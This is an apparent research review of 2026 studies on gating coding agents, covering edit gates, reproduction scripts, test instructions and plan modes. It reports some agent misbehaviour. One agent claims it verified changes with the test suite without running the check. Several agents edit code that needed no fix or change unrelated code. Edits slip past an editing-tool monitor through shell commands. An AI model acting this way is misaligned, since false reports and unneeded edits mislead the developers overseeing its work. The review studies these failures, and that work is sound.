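*Before the First Edit?* (Varun, 2026) audits the runs that Patel and colleagues published and shows how easily a gate can miss edits. Patel and colleagues' gate monitors calls to the editing tool. In a small harness called Pi, it never triggered in 239 of 500 runs, yet 136 of those 239 ended with changes to an existing Python file. In 128 of the 136, a call to the editing tool on one of the changed files had returned an error. In 90, a shell command that appeared to write to the same file followed the failed call.

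Searching for such commands by their wording can also miss some. A search for common writing commands and successful editor calls left 47 of the 136 runs unexplained. Copy and move commands explained 22 of them, and Python code that wrote to the file explained 24 more.

Varun avoids guessing which actions will change code by hashing every Python file before and after each action. In 76 runs with a small local model, 15 changed the project's Python code, and the log shows that the guidance arrived before the first change in all 15. Every change came through the editing tool, so these runs don't test whether a gate can predict whether a shell command will change code. Hashing after each action is enough to study premature edits, but it detects a change only after it has happened. To prevent such edits, a gate would need to undo the change or run the command in a copy of the project first.

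### When the same model writes the conditions

In ECLoop, the same model acts as the agent and writes the conditions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it may overlook the same things in both roles. If GPT-5-mini doesn't consider that other code might rely on the error from `load_price`, it may also fail to propose looking for such code. Tying the conditions to the project's structure reduces this risk but can't remove it, because the model still decides which parts of the structure matter.

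Advice from the agent's own model did little in Patel and colleagues' experiments. They restored 223 failed Qwen3-coder runs to a point before the first edit and let the agent continue in different ways:

| What the agent received | Failed tasks then solved, out of 223 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 |
| A request to reconsider its reasoning | 13 |
| A plan from a separate call to the same model | 12 |
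| A plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 |

ECLoop did much better than this without a stronger model. With GPT-5-mini in mini-swe-agent, it solved 68 of the 219 tasks that the plain agent had failed. The two experiments are not directly comparable, since ECLoop's runs started from scratch and some of the 68 would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. A plausible reason for the difference is that writing a good plan requires knowing the right fix, while writing "read the code that calls this function" requires knowing only that the callers could matter. The evidence the agent then finds is also new to both roles.

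Xu and colleagues suggest using a stronger or independent model to write the conditions, but they did not test one. Using one would add relatively little to the cost of a run, because ECLoop writes the conditions once per task, while the agent calls its model at every step.

### Clear reports and familiar projects

ECLoop derives its conditions from the bug report, so it benefits from the clear descriptions in SWE-bench Verified. Xu and colleagues expect it to produce irrelevant conditions or miss important ones when reports are vague.

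These two errors have different consequences. If a report says only that "the shop is broken" and ECLoop requires the agent to inspect the login code, the agent can open that file and continue, using a few extra tokens. If ECLoop omits `checkout.py` from its conditions, the gate allows the edit and records no missing evidence, so an unverified action looks verified in the log. Xu and colleagues propose clarifying the report before writing the conditions, which would help only if somebody can supply the missing details.

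The tasks are also less varied than their number suggests. All 500 concern Python projects, and software developer Simon Willison counted 231 from Django, a web framework. Xu and colleagues did not test ECLoop on other programming languages or on requests for new features. Conditions may be harder to write for a new feature, because the function the agent has to add doesn't exist yet and has no callers to inspect.

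## Requiring an agent to reproduce a bug before fixing it

An agent can read every relevant file and still be wrong about whether a bug exists or what triggers it. Running the code can settle both questions. Before changing anything, the agent writes a reproduction script, a small program that makes the reported failure happen. After the fix, it runs the script again.

Early SWE-bench harnesses such as SWE-agent (2024) recommended in their prompts that the agent reproduce a bug before fixing it. Later prompts, including one in *ORACLE-SWE* (2026), still tell the agent to confirm the problem with a script, edit the code and rerun the script.

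### What each step proves

For the crash in the online shop, the script might look like this:

```
add_item("mug", price=None)
page = open_catalogue()
assert "mug" in page
```

The last line makes the script fail unless the mug appears on the page. The agent then goes through four steps:

1. It writes the script. This proves nothing yet, but the agent has to commit to a particular trigger and a particular correct result.
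2. It runs the script on the unchanged code. If the script fails with the error in the bug report, the bug exists and the agent knows one way to trigger it. If the script fails because of a missing package, the agent has learned nothing about the bug.
3. It edits the code.
4. It runs the same script again. A pass shows that the edit removed the failure in this one case.

The edit that made `load_price` return zero would pass step 4, because the mug now appears in the catalogue. The script never reaches the checkout, so it would miss the problem there. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends reporting a successful reproduction separately from the results of regression tests, which check that the rest of the program still works.

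A pass in step 4 is useful but limited evidence that the fix is correct. In *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair*, Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2026) had an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro try to fix 120 bugs at Google, 20 times each. When they told it to write a test before the fix, 17% of attempts produced a fix that passed the developers' test. Among attempts where the agent's test failed before the fix and passed after it, the share was 48%, so more than half of those fixes were still wrong.

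### How a wrong script misleads the repair

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) gives an example from SymPy, a mathematics library that left out the brackets around some denominators when it printed formulas. One script checked only that the output differed from the known wrong text, so it accepted both the correct fix and a patch that avoided the problem by rewriting the formula. Another script required the rewritten formula, so it accepted the bad patch and rejected the correct fix.

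To measure the effect of such scripts, the researchers took scripts from four generators and gave them to GPT-5-mini in OpenHands, an open-source harness. They compared each run with a run on the same task without a script:

| What the script accepts | Pairs of runs | Success rate without the script | Success rate with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct fix and few wrong ones | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% |
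| The correct fix and many wrong ones | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Not the correct fix | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% |

The gain in the first row probably overstates how much good scripts help. The researchers sorted the scripts by how well they agreed with the benchmark's hidden tests, which also decide whether a run succeeds. A script that agrees closely with those tests therefore shows the agent some of what they check. Outside a benchmark, nobody can sort scripts this way before the bug is fixed.

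When the agent writes both the script and the fix, one misunderstanding can make both wrong. In another experiment in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, both were wrong on 19.9% of tasks, compared with the 10.6% expected if the errors were independent. Even a valid script can miss a wrong fix. In 80 of the 166 tasks that the agent failed, the correct fix would have passed the agent's script, but its wrong fix passed too, and the agent stopped there.

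### Bugs that somebody has already fixed

If the script passes in step 2, the bug may no longer exist. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) introduces FixedBench, a benchmark that tests what agents do in this situation. For each of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the researchers applied the developers' fix as the project's latest commit (saved change), then gave the agent the original bug report. The correct response was to leave the code alone, though the agent could add tests or change comments and documentation without penalty.

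They ran five models in the four harnesses made for them, and also ran GPT-5.3 Codex in Sorcar, an open-source harness. The table shows how often each agent changed the code anyway:

| Model and harness | Bug report only | Told to reproduce first | Told to reproduce first and to stop if the bug is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 35.0% | 34.5% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini in Codex | 39.5% | 52.5% | 11.5% |
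| GPT-5.3 Codex in Sorcar | 42.4% | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex in Codex | 32.0% | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-122B in Qwen Code | 49.7% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Gemini CLI | 63.5% | – | – |

The last three rows come from Vaughan (2026), *Coding Agents Are 'Fixing' Correct Code*. The 32.0% figure is slightly too low to match Gloaguen and colleagues' own statement that every model made edits in at least a third of cases.

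Telling the agent to reproduce the bug first did not reduce unnecessary edits. It made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.4 mini edited more often, by a margin too large to be chance. The wording may be partly responsible, since the prompt told the agent to reproduce the issue and "then fix the issue" without saying what to do if the bug didn't appear. The successful prompt included an instruction for that case: "report that and don't make changes".

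Claude Sonnet 4.6's trajectories support this explanation. With only the bug report, it tried to reproduce the bug before editing in 42.5% of runs. The plain instruction raised this to 70.0%, and the version that allowed it to stop raised it to 81.5%. The agent recognised that the bug was already fixed in 79.5% of runs with the plain instruction and 81.0% with the other. It usually had the evidence it needed in both cases, but was more likely to leave the code unchanged when the prompt allowed that. A language model classified these trajectories and made a fair number of mistakes compared with human labels, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

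ETH Zurich's SRI Lab describes runs from a separate sample of tasks. In one, GPT-5.4 mini edited Django's code for connecting to a PostgreSQL database, ran the relevant test only afterwards, and submitted the unnecessary change. When the prompt allowed it to stop, it reproduced the issue first and made no changes to the project. In another run, GLM-5 found that an earlier commit had already fixed the reported bug, then changed unrelated code to fix a bug that didn't exist.

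A gate that only requires the agent to run a reproduction script before editing would have allowed many of these edits. The harness would also have to check the result and refuse the edit if the script passed. Gloaguen and colleagues tested only prompts, so they don't show how well such a gate would work.

When GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning setting was raised from lowest to highest, the share of runs with unnecessary edits fell only from 38.5% to 34.2%, which could be chance. The prompt that allowed the agent to stop still reduced unnecessary edits when Gloaguen and colleagues removed the project's history and left the agent to install the required packages, from 50.0% to 27.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 47.5% to 15.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. On the ordinary versions of the tasks, where the bug was still present, the prompt caused no measurable drop in success.

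### When a bug is only partly fixed

The same prompt makes agents more likely to stop when a bug still needs work. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this on 150 tasks in which they had applied a faulty patch from GPT-5 nano, a weaker model:

| Model and prompt | Made no change to the code | Fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 70.7% | 8.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reproduce first and stop if the bug is gone | 81.3% | 6.0% |
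| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 77.3% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, reproduce first and stop if the bug is gone | 93.6% | 2.9% |

Most of this error existed before the prompt changed. On the same tasks without the faulty patch, the two models fixed 27.3% and 24.4% of the bugs, so the patch alone lowered the fix rate much more than the instruction did. The further fall in fixed bugs is small enough to be chance. The rise in runs where the agent changed nothing still matters, because a developer who reads that a bug is gone may close the report.

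*SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django bug that shows how a partial fix can pass a reproduction test. Django's admin site displayed Chinese characters in some data fields as codes such as `\u4e2d`, both in the form for editing a record and on the read-only page. The form and the page needed separate fixes, but a test generator produced a test for the form only. The agent fixed the form in `forms/fields.py`, saw the test pass and submitted, but the read-only page still showed the codes.

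Now suppose another agent receives the original bug report after somebody has merged this patch, along with the instruction to stop if the bug is gone:

1. It writes a script that puts Chinese text in a field and opens the editing form.
2. The script passes because the first patch fixed the form.
3. The agent reports that the bug is gone and makes no change.
4. The read-only page, which depends on `admin/utils.py`, still shows the codes.

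The agent could run its script on the code from before the first patch. A failure there would show that the script can detect the bug and didn't pass merely because it tested the wrong thing. But this script would fail on the old code and pass on the new, so the check would make the agent more confident in a wrong conclusion. The agent needs a second script for the read-only page, and it will write one only if it realises that the report covers more than the form.

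### Writing the script before the fix

There is only weak evidence that reproducing a bug first helps by preventing the agent from shaping the script around its own fix. When Cheng and colleagues told their agent to write the test first, it edited a test file before any other file in 79% of attempts that edited anything, compared with 25% when it could choose the order. The share of attempts whose fix passed the developers' test was almost the same, at 17% and 18%. Writing the test first also took more steps.

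*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* found a similar result with GPT-5-mini on 433 tasks. Forbidding source edits until the agent had written a script raised the share of valid scripts from 72.7% to 82.6%, but the success rate was 61.0% with the rule and 61.4% without it.

The rule did help when combined with a method for making scripts stricter, in which a model writes deliberately faulty versions of the current fix and the agent strengthens its script if too many of them pass. The agent solved 69.4% of tasks with both the rule and this method, compared with 62.4% with the method but not the rule. The full system cost $0.84 per task, compared with $0.56 for an agent that wrote a script and a fix without either addition.

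### SWE-Doctor and runtime evidence

Guo and colleagues' system, SWE-Doctor, reproduces the bug in a separate stage before the agent starts on a patch. To avoid partial fixes like the one in Django, a language model first lists the behaviours that the bug report asks for and writes a test for each. The system runs each test on the unchanged code and revises the test until it fails for the intended reason.

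A second agent then runs the failing tests in a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows its internal values. The harness rejects any diagnosis the agent makes before it has looked at the running program. mini-swe-agent then uses the diagnoses and the list of required behaviours to write the patch. SWE-Doctor does not strictly require a diagnosis, because mini-swe-agent still attempts a patch if the earlier stages produce none.

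Guo and colleagues added the debugging stage because better test generators alone had not helped. On 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, mini-swe-agent with GPT-5.4 solved 74 when it wrote its own reproduction scripts. When it was given tests from each of three specialised generators in turn, it solved 71, 71 and 73. The generators had produced valid tests, which failed on the buggy code and passed on the correct fix, for only 50, 42 and 70 of the bugs. But in *ReProAgent* (2026), feedback from reproduction tests raised the number of successful repairs on SWE-bench Verified from 194 to 226. Its repair process was deliberately simple, which may have left more room for improvement than there is in an agent that already reproduces bugs itself.

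The full SWE-Doctor system did better, especially on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. These are averages over five models, on bug-fixing tasks in Python:

| Benchmark | Success rate, mini-swe-agent | Success rate, SWE-Doctor | Cost per task, mini-swe-agent | Cost per task, SWE-Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 436 tasks | 73.7% | 75.7% | $0.23 | $0.43 |
| SWE-bench Pro, 107 tasks | 50.5% | 59.4% | $0.52 | $0.64 |

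This works out at about $10 for each additional bug solved on SWE-bench Verified and $1.35 on SWE-bench Pro.

Guo and colleagues' success rates for bugs with valid tests, bugs with invalid tests and all bugs imply that SWE-Doctor produced valid tests for about 60% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified and a quarter of those in SWE-bench Pro. The paper doesn't report these shares directly. On SWE-bench Pro, SWE-Doctor's success rate was 8.3 points higher than mini-swe-agent's where the tests were valid and 9.2 points higher where they were not. Successful reproduction therefore can't account for most of the gain. An invalid test still runs the relevant code, and the agent may learn something from watching it run.

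The ablation is too small to show which part matters most. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Pro with GPT-5.4-mini, the full system solved 28. It solved 24 without the debugging stage and 23 or 24 with another test generator. Mini-swe-agent alone solved 22. There is stronger evidence that the full system outperforms mini-swe-agent, because over five runs on those tasks it averaged 54.0%, compared with 42.4% for mini-swe-agent.

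### EviACT and enforced checks

*EviACT* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter system. The harness first runs reproduction tests that a language model wrote from the bug report. It uses the function names and error messages in the failure log to choose three suspect passages of code, which the agent has to work on. A compile gate rejects any patch that doesn't apply cleanly or contains syntax errors. A test gate then requires the reproduction tests to pass before the harness runs the full regression tests. If patches keep failing, the harness goes back to choosing suspect passages. Unlike ECLoop, EviACT never waives its checks, and it accepts no patch that fails its tests.

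Meng and colleagues compared EviACT with mini-swe-agent, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro for both and allowing 45 minutes and 56 tool calls per task. SWE-bench Lite contains bugs with small fixes in a single file, and SWE-bench Live contains more recent bugs:

| Benchmark | Success rate, mini-swe-agent | Success rate, EviACT | Cost per task, mini-swe-agent | Cost per task, EviACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | 65.6% | 75.6% | $0.05 | $0.08 |
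| SWE-bench Lite, 300 tasks | 66.3% | 81.0% | $0.06 | $0.01 |
| SWE-bench Live, 100 tasks | 25.0% | 44.0% | $0.08 | $0.07 |

EviACT's gain on SWE-bench Verified may depend on the limits set for the runs. Guo and colleagues ran the same model in mini-swe-agent on the benchmark's 436 bug-fixing tasks and got 75.2%, about the same as EviACT's result on all 500 tasks. Mini-swe-agent may have needed more than 56 tool calls to reach that score.

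The ablation, on SWE-bench Lite, includes a direct test of enforcement. In the advisory version, the harness ran all the same checks and showed the agent the results, but blocked nothing:

| Version | Success rate, average of three runs |
|---|---|
| No checks | 68.3% |
| Suspect passages only | 70.3% |
| Compile gate only | 75.5% |
| Test gate only | 75.2% |
| All three as advice | 72.7% |
| All three enforced | 81.0% |

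Enforcement added 8.3 points and cut the cost per task from $0.034 to $0.01. Counting a task as solved if at least two of the three runs succeeded, 42 tasks were solved only with enforcement and 11 only with advice, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But this comparison covers all three checks together. The test gate's 6.8-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of reproducing the bug first either, because the gate also includes rerunning the tests after the edit.

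Meng and colleagues don't report how many of the generated tests were valid. This matters because a strict test gate should block correct patches whenever the test is wrong. With Claude Opus 5.5, EviACT solved 95.7% of SWE-bench Lite, so if the gate worked as they describe, nearly every bug must have had a test that a correct patch could pass. The three generators that Guo and colleagues tried produced valid tests for only 42% to 70% of bugs. The tasks and models differ, but the gap is large enough that the result needs an explanation.

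Some wrong patches also passed every test. Meng and colleagues examined 100 passing patches from four benchmarks and judged 78 correct. Twelve did not properly fix the bug, for example because they handled only the input that the tests used, and the remaining 10 were unclear.

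## Instructions to write tests, and instructions not to

Many coding agents can submit a fix without testing it. The prompt recommends testing, but the agent decides whether to write a test and what it should check. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do when they have this choice and what changes when the prompt tells them to write tests or not to.

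The study began with 3,000 published runs, in which six models each attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified using mini-swe-agent. The default prompt only recommends testing edge cases. The study then added 2,000 runs, in which four of the models attempted the same tasks with prompts that told them either to write new test files or not to.

### Test files and success in six models

With the default prompt, the models differed enormously in how often they wrote tests:

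| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 wrote a test file in 12 of the 500 tasks, yet it solved 42 more tasks than Kimi K2 Thinking, which wrote one for almost every task. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't mean that writing tests is harmful.

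GPT-5.2 may still have tested its code, because Chen and colleagues counted only new Python files whose names marked them as tests. The count would miss runs of the project's existing tests and quick checks typed as Python into the command line.

Each model wrote tests at similar rates on the tasks it solved and the tasks it didn't. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrote them for 84.9% of solved tasks and 79.7% of unsolved ones. Agents that wrote test files ran them an average of 6.45 times on tasks they failed and 4.82 times on tasks they solved, probably because a hard bug takes more attempts.

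### Printed values and assertions

Chen and colleagues also looked at what the test files contained. They distinguished statements that print a value from assertions, which stop the program with an error if a condition is false. For the unpriced mug in the online shop, the two might look like this:

```
print(load_price("mug"))
assert load_price("mug") == 0
```

Five models wrote enough files to compare. Together, they printed values about five times as often as they wrote assertions (44,196 to 8,796). Between 70% and 78% of each model's print statements showed results, intermediate values or the contents of objects. More than half of the assertions required one exact value.

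Agents therefore use many of these files to inspect the program, much as they would open a source file. Nothing fails if a printed value is wrong, so the agent has to notice the mistake itself. An assertion checks the value automatically, but only against what the agent believes is correct, so the one above would pass with the harmful change to `load_price`.

This matters for any gate that requires a passing test, because a file that only prints values passes if it doesn't crash. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes a harness that avoids this problem by accepting a generated test only if it fails on the unchanged code.

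Better assertions can raise an agent's success rate. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues found in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) that the median test by Qwen3-Coder-30B contained no assertions. They trained the model partly by rewarding tests that rejected wrong fixes. Afterwards, the median test had 11 assertions, and the share of wrong fixes that passed the model's tests fell from 30.0% to 12.6%. When the trained model took over the testing and the original model still wrote the fixes, the success rate on 270 tasks not used in training rose from 31.9% to 36.5%.

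### Changing the instruction

Chen and colleagues told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new runnable test file. They told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write new test files or scripts, and removed the default advice about testing from their prompts.

| Model and instruction | Tasks with a new test file, before and after | Change in input tokens | Change in output tokens |
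|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, write tests | 2.4% and 95.6% | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, write tests | 62.0% and 97.8% | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, don't write tests | 97.6% and 30.2% | −49.0% | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, don't write tests | 88.4% and 14.6% | −32.9% | −14.0% |

When told to write tests, GPT-5.2 started writing test files on 93.2% of the tasks and Gemini 3 Pro on 36.8%. Gemini's figure is lower because it already wrote them on most of the other tasks, and with the new prompt it left them out of only 11 of the 500. Kimi, which was told not to write tests, followed its instruction least well and still wrote test files on 151 tasks. Each model received only one of the two instructions, so the results don't show whether agents find it harder to stop writing tests than to start.

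Kimi used far fewer input tokens because it made 35.4% fewer calls and each call was shorter, since the conversation contained less code and test output. Gemini's small changes in token use could easily be due to chance.

None of the four changes in success was statistically significant:

| Model and instruction | Tasks solved, before and after | Newly solved | Newly lost | 95% interval for the change, in points |
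|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, write tests | 359 and 359 | 27 | 27 | −2.8 to +2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, write tests | 371 and 366 | 17 | 22 | −3.4 to +1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, don't write tests | 317 and 304 | 43 | 56 | −6.4 to +1.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, don't write tests | 300 and 291 | 48 | 57 | −5.8 to +2.2 |

GPT-5.2's totals were identical, but the outcome changed on 54 tasks. Much of this could be ordinary variation. The 27 tasks it no longer solved are 7.5% of those it had solved, not far above the 5.6% failure rate in Patel and colleagues' restarted runs.

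### Why testing may still help

The prompts changed whether agents wrote new files, but in every version an agent could still run the project's existing tests or check a value from the command line. These results therefore don't show that agents can do without verification. They may also overstate compliance, because a script named `reproduce.py` would break the instruction given to Kimi and DeepSeek without counting as a test file.

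The intervals also don't rule out real losses. Kimi's extends to a loss of 6.4 points, or 32 of 500 tasks, which would matter to anyone considering the cheaper prompt. Chen and colleagues say their results don't establish that the two prompts are equally effective.

They ran each version only once per task, and some of the original runs used an older release of mini-swe-agent or reached the model through a different service. These differences could hide small effects of the prompt or partly produce them.

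Comparing DeepSeek's results across all 500 tasks avoids the misleading patterns that sorting tasks by the agent's behaviour can create. For example, a run that goes wrong early may fail and also end without a test file. On the 373 tasks where DeepSeek stopped writing test files, it lost 49 and gained 28, a split that would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. On the other 127 it gained 20 and lost 8, which is almost as unlikely. Those 127 include 58 tasks on which DeepSeek wrote no test file in the original runs. It solved only 23 of them then, which left more room for improvement on a second attempt.

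### Writing the tests before the code

Test-driven development is an older practice in which a programmer writes a failing test, writes just enough code to make it pass, and then tidies the code. An agent can use the same method for new features, where there is no bug to reproduce.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TDD-Agent*, tried this on 455 tasks from RepoEval, which asks for the missing body of a function in a real Python project. Their agent writes tests first, then writes the function, runs the tests and revises both over as many as ten rounds. It can't see or run the project's own tests, which decide whether it succeeded. These were the success rates when they removed parts of the method:

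| Version | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests, no revision | 68.4% | 73.6% | 53.0% |
| Tests first, no revision | 69.9% | 76.5% | 54.5% |
| No tests, agent reviews and revises its code | 72.1% | 81.5% | 54.1% |
| Tests first, agent revises only the code | 70.1% | 79.6% | 57.4% |
| Tests first, agent revises both | 78.2% | 90.8% | 59.3% |

Writing tests first added only 1.5 to 2.9 points on its own. In a separate experiment with short programming problems, removing the request for tests from a prompt lowered success by 0.6 to 1.7 points. The full method did much better, but no version wrote the tests after the code, so the results don't show that the order matters.

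Two of the three models did better with no tests than with tests they couldn't correct. The first tests were sometimes wrong, and the agent then had to fit its code to them. Letting the agent change its tests solves that problem, but *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a pass after such a change may mean that the agent either improved the test or weakened it. In most of the full method's remaining failures, the code passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's tests.

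The model also has to identify why a test failed. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) reports that a test-driven method raised the accuracy of web applications from 67.8% to 91.5% on 20 projects with Anthropic's Sonnet. The method produced no consistent gain when Qwen3.5 both wrote the application and interpreted the failures.

### Counting newly broken tests

A success rate doesn't distinguish a patch that only fails to fix a bug from one that also breaks the rest of the program. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) measured that damage separately in *TDAD*. They gave 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks to a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder-30B that could run on a home computer, and counted how many previously passing tests failed after each patch.

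One version of the prompt added test-first instructions. Another also added a map listing the existing tests related to each source file, so that the agent could look up which tests to run after an edit. In the online shop, an agent that had edited `prices.py` could use such a map to find the checkout tests.

| Version | Previously passing tests that broke | Patches submitted | Patches that broke at least one test | Tasks solved |
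|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 86 | 26 | 31 |
| Test-first instructions | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 75 | 25 | 31 |
| Test-first instructions and map | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) | 74 | 25 | 29 |

Alonso and colleagues conclude that telling a small model how to test did harm, while telling it which tests to run helped. They suggest that the long instructions took up space the model needed for the project's code and encouraged it to attempt larger changes.

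The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because about the same number of patches broke something in all three versions. Most of the difference comes from five tasks that the paper lists as severe cases. On three of them, the agent with test-first instructions broke every previously passing test, while the agent with the default prompt broke four tests or submitted nothing. Without the five tasks, the agent broke 156 tests with the default prompt, 112 with test-first instructions and 143 with the map. The agent with the map submitted no patch on four of the five, which helped keep its total low.

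Submitting nothing is better than submitting a patch that breaks everything, so the map may still have been useful. But the experiment doesn't show that test-first instructions generally make agents break more code. Alonso and colleagues report no significance tests and warn that the effect may not appear in stronger models.

### Telling the agent to run existing tests

Many projects contain a file of instructions for coding agents, often called `AGENTS.md`, which may explain how to run the tests. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that four agents ran more tests when they had such a file. Costs rose by about 20%, and success rates did not change significantly. The agents also searched and read more, so the extra tests account for only part of the increase in cost.

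Instructions can also reduce unnecessary testing. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) studied a project whose full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. The project's guide warns that the suite is slow. Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.67 times per attempt without the guide, 2.44 times with the guide in its prompt and 1.67 times when it could look the guide up. These differences could be chance, since they come from only a few tasks. Across all 15 of Claude's tasks, the success rate barely changed.

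Developers also share longer procedures, called skills, that an agent can load for a particular kind of work. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 of them and found that four helped significantly and two did harm. Two of the four helpful ones explain how to write tests, in Go and Java. This is weak evidence that skills for writing tests help, because even if all 98 skills were useless, about five would pass the 5% significance threshold by chance.

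An agent may also misreport what it has run. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) describes an agent that said it had "verified the changes with the test suite" without running the required check. In another example, an agent was told to run one test file once but ran it twice.

### Having the harness run them

A harness can run the tests itself instead of relying on what the agent reports. *PerfAgent* (2026) describes one for agents that make existing code faster. After each round of changes, the harness runs the existing tests that the edited code affects and returns any failures to the agent. The final patches were correct more often than when the agent chose its own tests. Selecting only the affected tests cut the number of tests by 47% to 99%, depending on the project.

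Speeding up code suits this method well because the program's behaviour should stay the same. Bug fixes and new features are harder because some existing tests may expect the old behaviour. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) describes a code change that made three tests fail and left another passing but outdated. The agents repaired the three failing tests but missed the outdated one. Codex found the failures by running the full suite, and stopped once every test passed and the tests covered enough of the code.

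The harness also has to act on the result. Mohsin and colleagues built a search that scored each possible fix higher if the existing tests passed and the agent's reproduction script ran the changed lines. Removing both checks reduced the number of solved tasks only from 264 to 261 out of 500. However, a fix that failed the existing tests could still score high enough to end the search, because the harness treated the failures as if they predated the fix. The small difference is therefore weak evidence about whether a gate that rejects fixes which break tests would help.

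Existing tests can't protect behaviour they don't cover. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of requests for the same project, each in a new conversation. Breaking something that already worked was the most common first failure for every model, at 37% to 55%. In 1,251 cases, a change broke tests that should have kept passing. In 126 of these, it broke only the original project's tests, and in 1,111 it broke hidden tests for something the agent had added for an earlier request.

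If an agent added tests for each request to the project's test suite, later runs might catch more of these failures. Each task in Chen and colleagues' study ends after a single fix, so the study can't measure this benefit.

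## Making the agent write a plan before it acts

Developers use the word "planning" for three arrangements, which differ in whether the agent has to look at anything before it makes a change.

The simplest way to make an agent plan is to ask for a plan in the prompt. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents' work degrades over a series of changes, includes the line "Before coding plan out what you need to implement" in one of its prompts. The agent writes its plan and carries on, and nothing happens if it later ignores the plan.

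A harness can also store the plan outside the conversation and show the model the current version at every step. This keeps the plan in the model's context during a long run, but it doesn't restrict when the agent can edit.

A read-only plan mode is the only planning arrangement that acts as a gate, because the harness blocks changes until a person approves the plan. Until then, the agent can do little except inspect, although the harness doesn't check what the agent inspects.

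### Read-only plan modes

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes how this works in Claude Code:

1. The user switches the session to plan mode or starts a request with `/plan`.
2. The agent reads files and runs shell commands to explore the project, while the harness blocks edits. A second model usually reviews the shell commands. Where that model is unavailable, the harness asks the user about any command that is not on a built-in read-only list.
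3. The agent presents a plan.
4. The user approves it, asks for changes or edits its text directly.
5. After approval, the harness leaves plan mode and the agent starts editing. The user can review each edit or let the agent continue alone.

The block doesn't apply in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. Plan mode is then only an instruction.

Anthropic sets no minimum amount of reading. In the shop example, the agent could open `prices.py`, propose that `load_price` return zero, and ask for approval. The user would have reason to reject this plan only if they knew that `checkout.py` relies on the error. An optional setting lets the user clear the planning conversation when they approve the plan. The agent then starts editing with the plan in its prompt, but without the code it read while planning.

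Google's Gemini CLI has a similar mode that restricts the agent to a subset of its tools (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, 2026). *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a different design, in which a separate planning agent has no tools for writing and the main agent keeps its full set. The developers had first tried switching the main agent into a planning state, but it sometimes failed to switch back and stayed read-only until somebody intervened.

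### A stored plan in four models

Fan and colleagues tested a stored plan by running their research harness with and without it, with the full tool set in both versions. With planning on, the prompt requires the agent to write a plan as its first action on any task of about three or more steps. The agent then marks one item at a time as in progress and ticks it off when it is done.

These were the results on SWE-bench Verified. In each pair, the first figure is without planning:

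| Model | Success rate | Cost per task | Runs that ended without an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% and 25.2% | $0.02 and $0.09 | 68.6% and 27.8% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% and 44.0% | $0.25 and $0.34 | 15.6% and 24.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% and 65.8% | $3.31 and $2.33 | 1.4% and 2.4% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% and 68.6% | $4.65 and $3.14 | 2.0% and 1.2% |

Only the 30B model's change in success was statistically significant. Without a plan, its median run lasted five steps, and 58.4% of its runs ended while it was still looking for the code it needed to change. With a plan, the median was 40 steps, and the share that ended during the search fell to 10.4%. The plan reduced one kind of premature commitment, giving up early.

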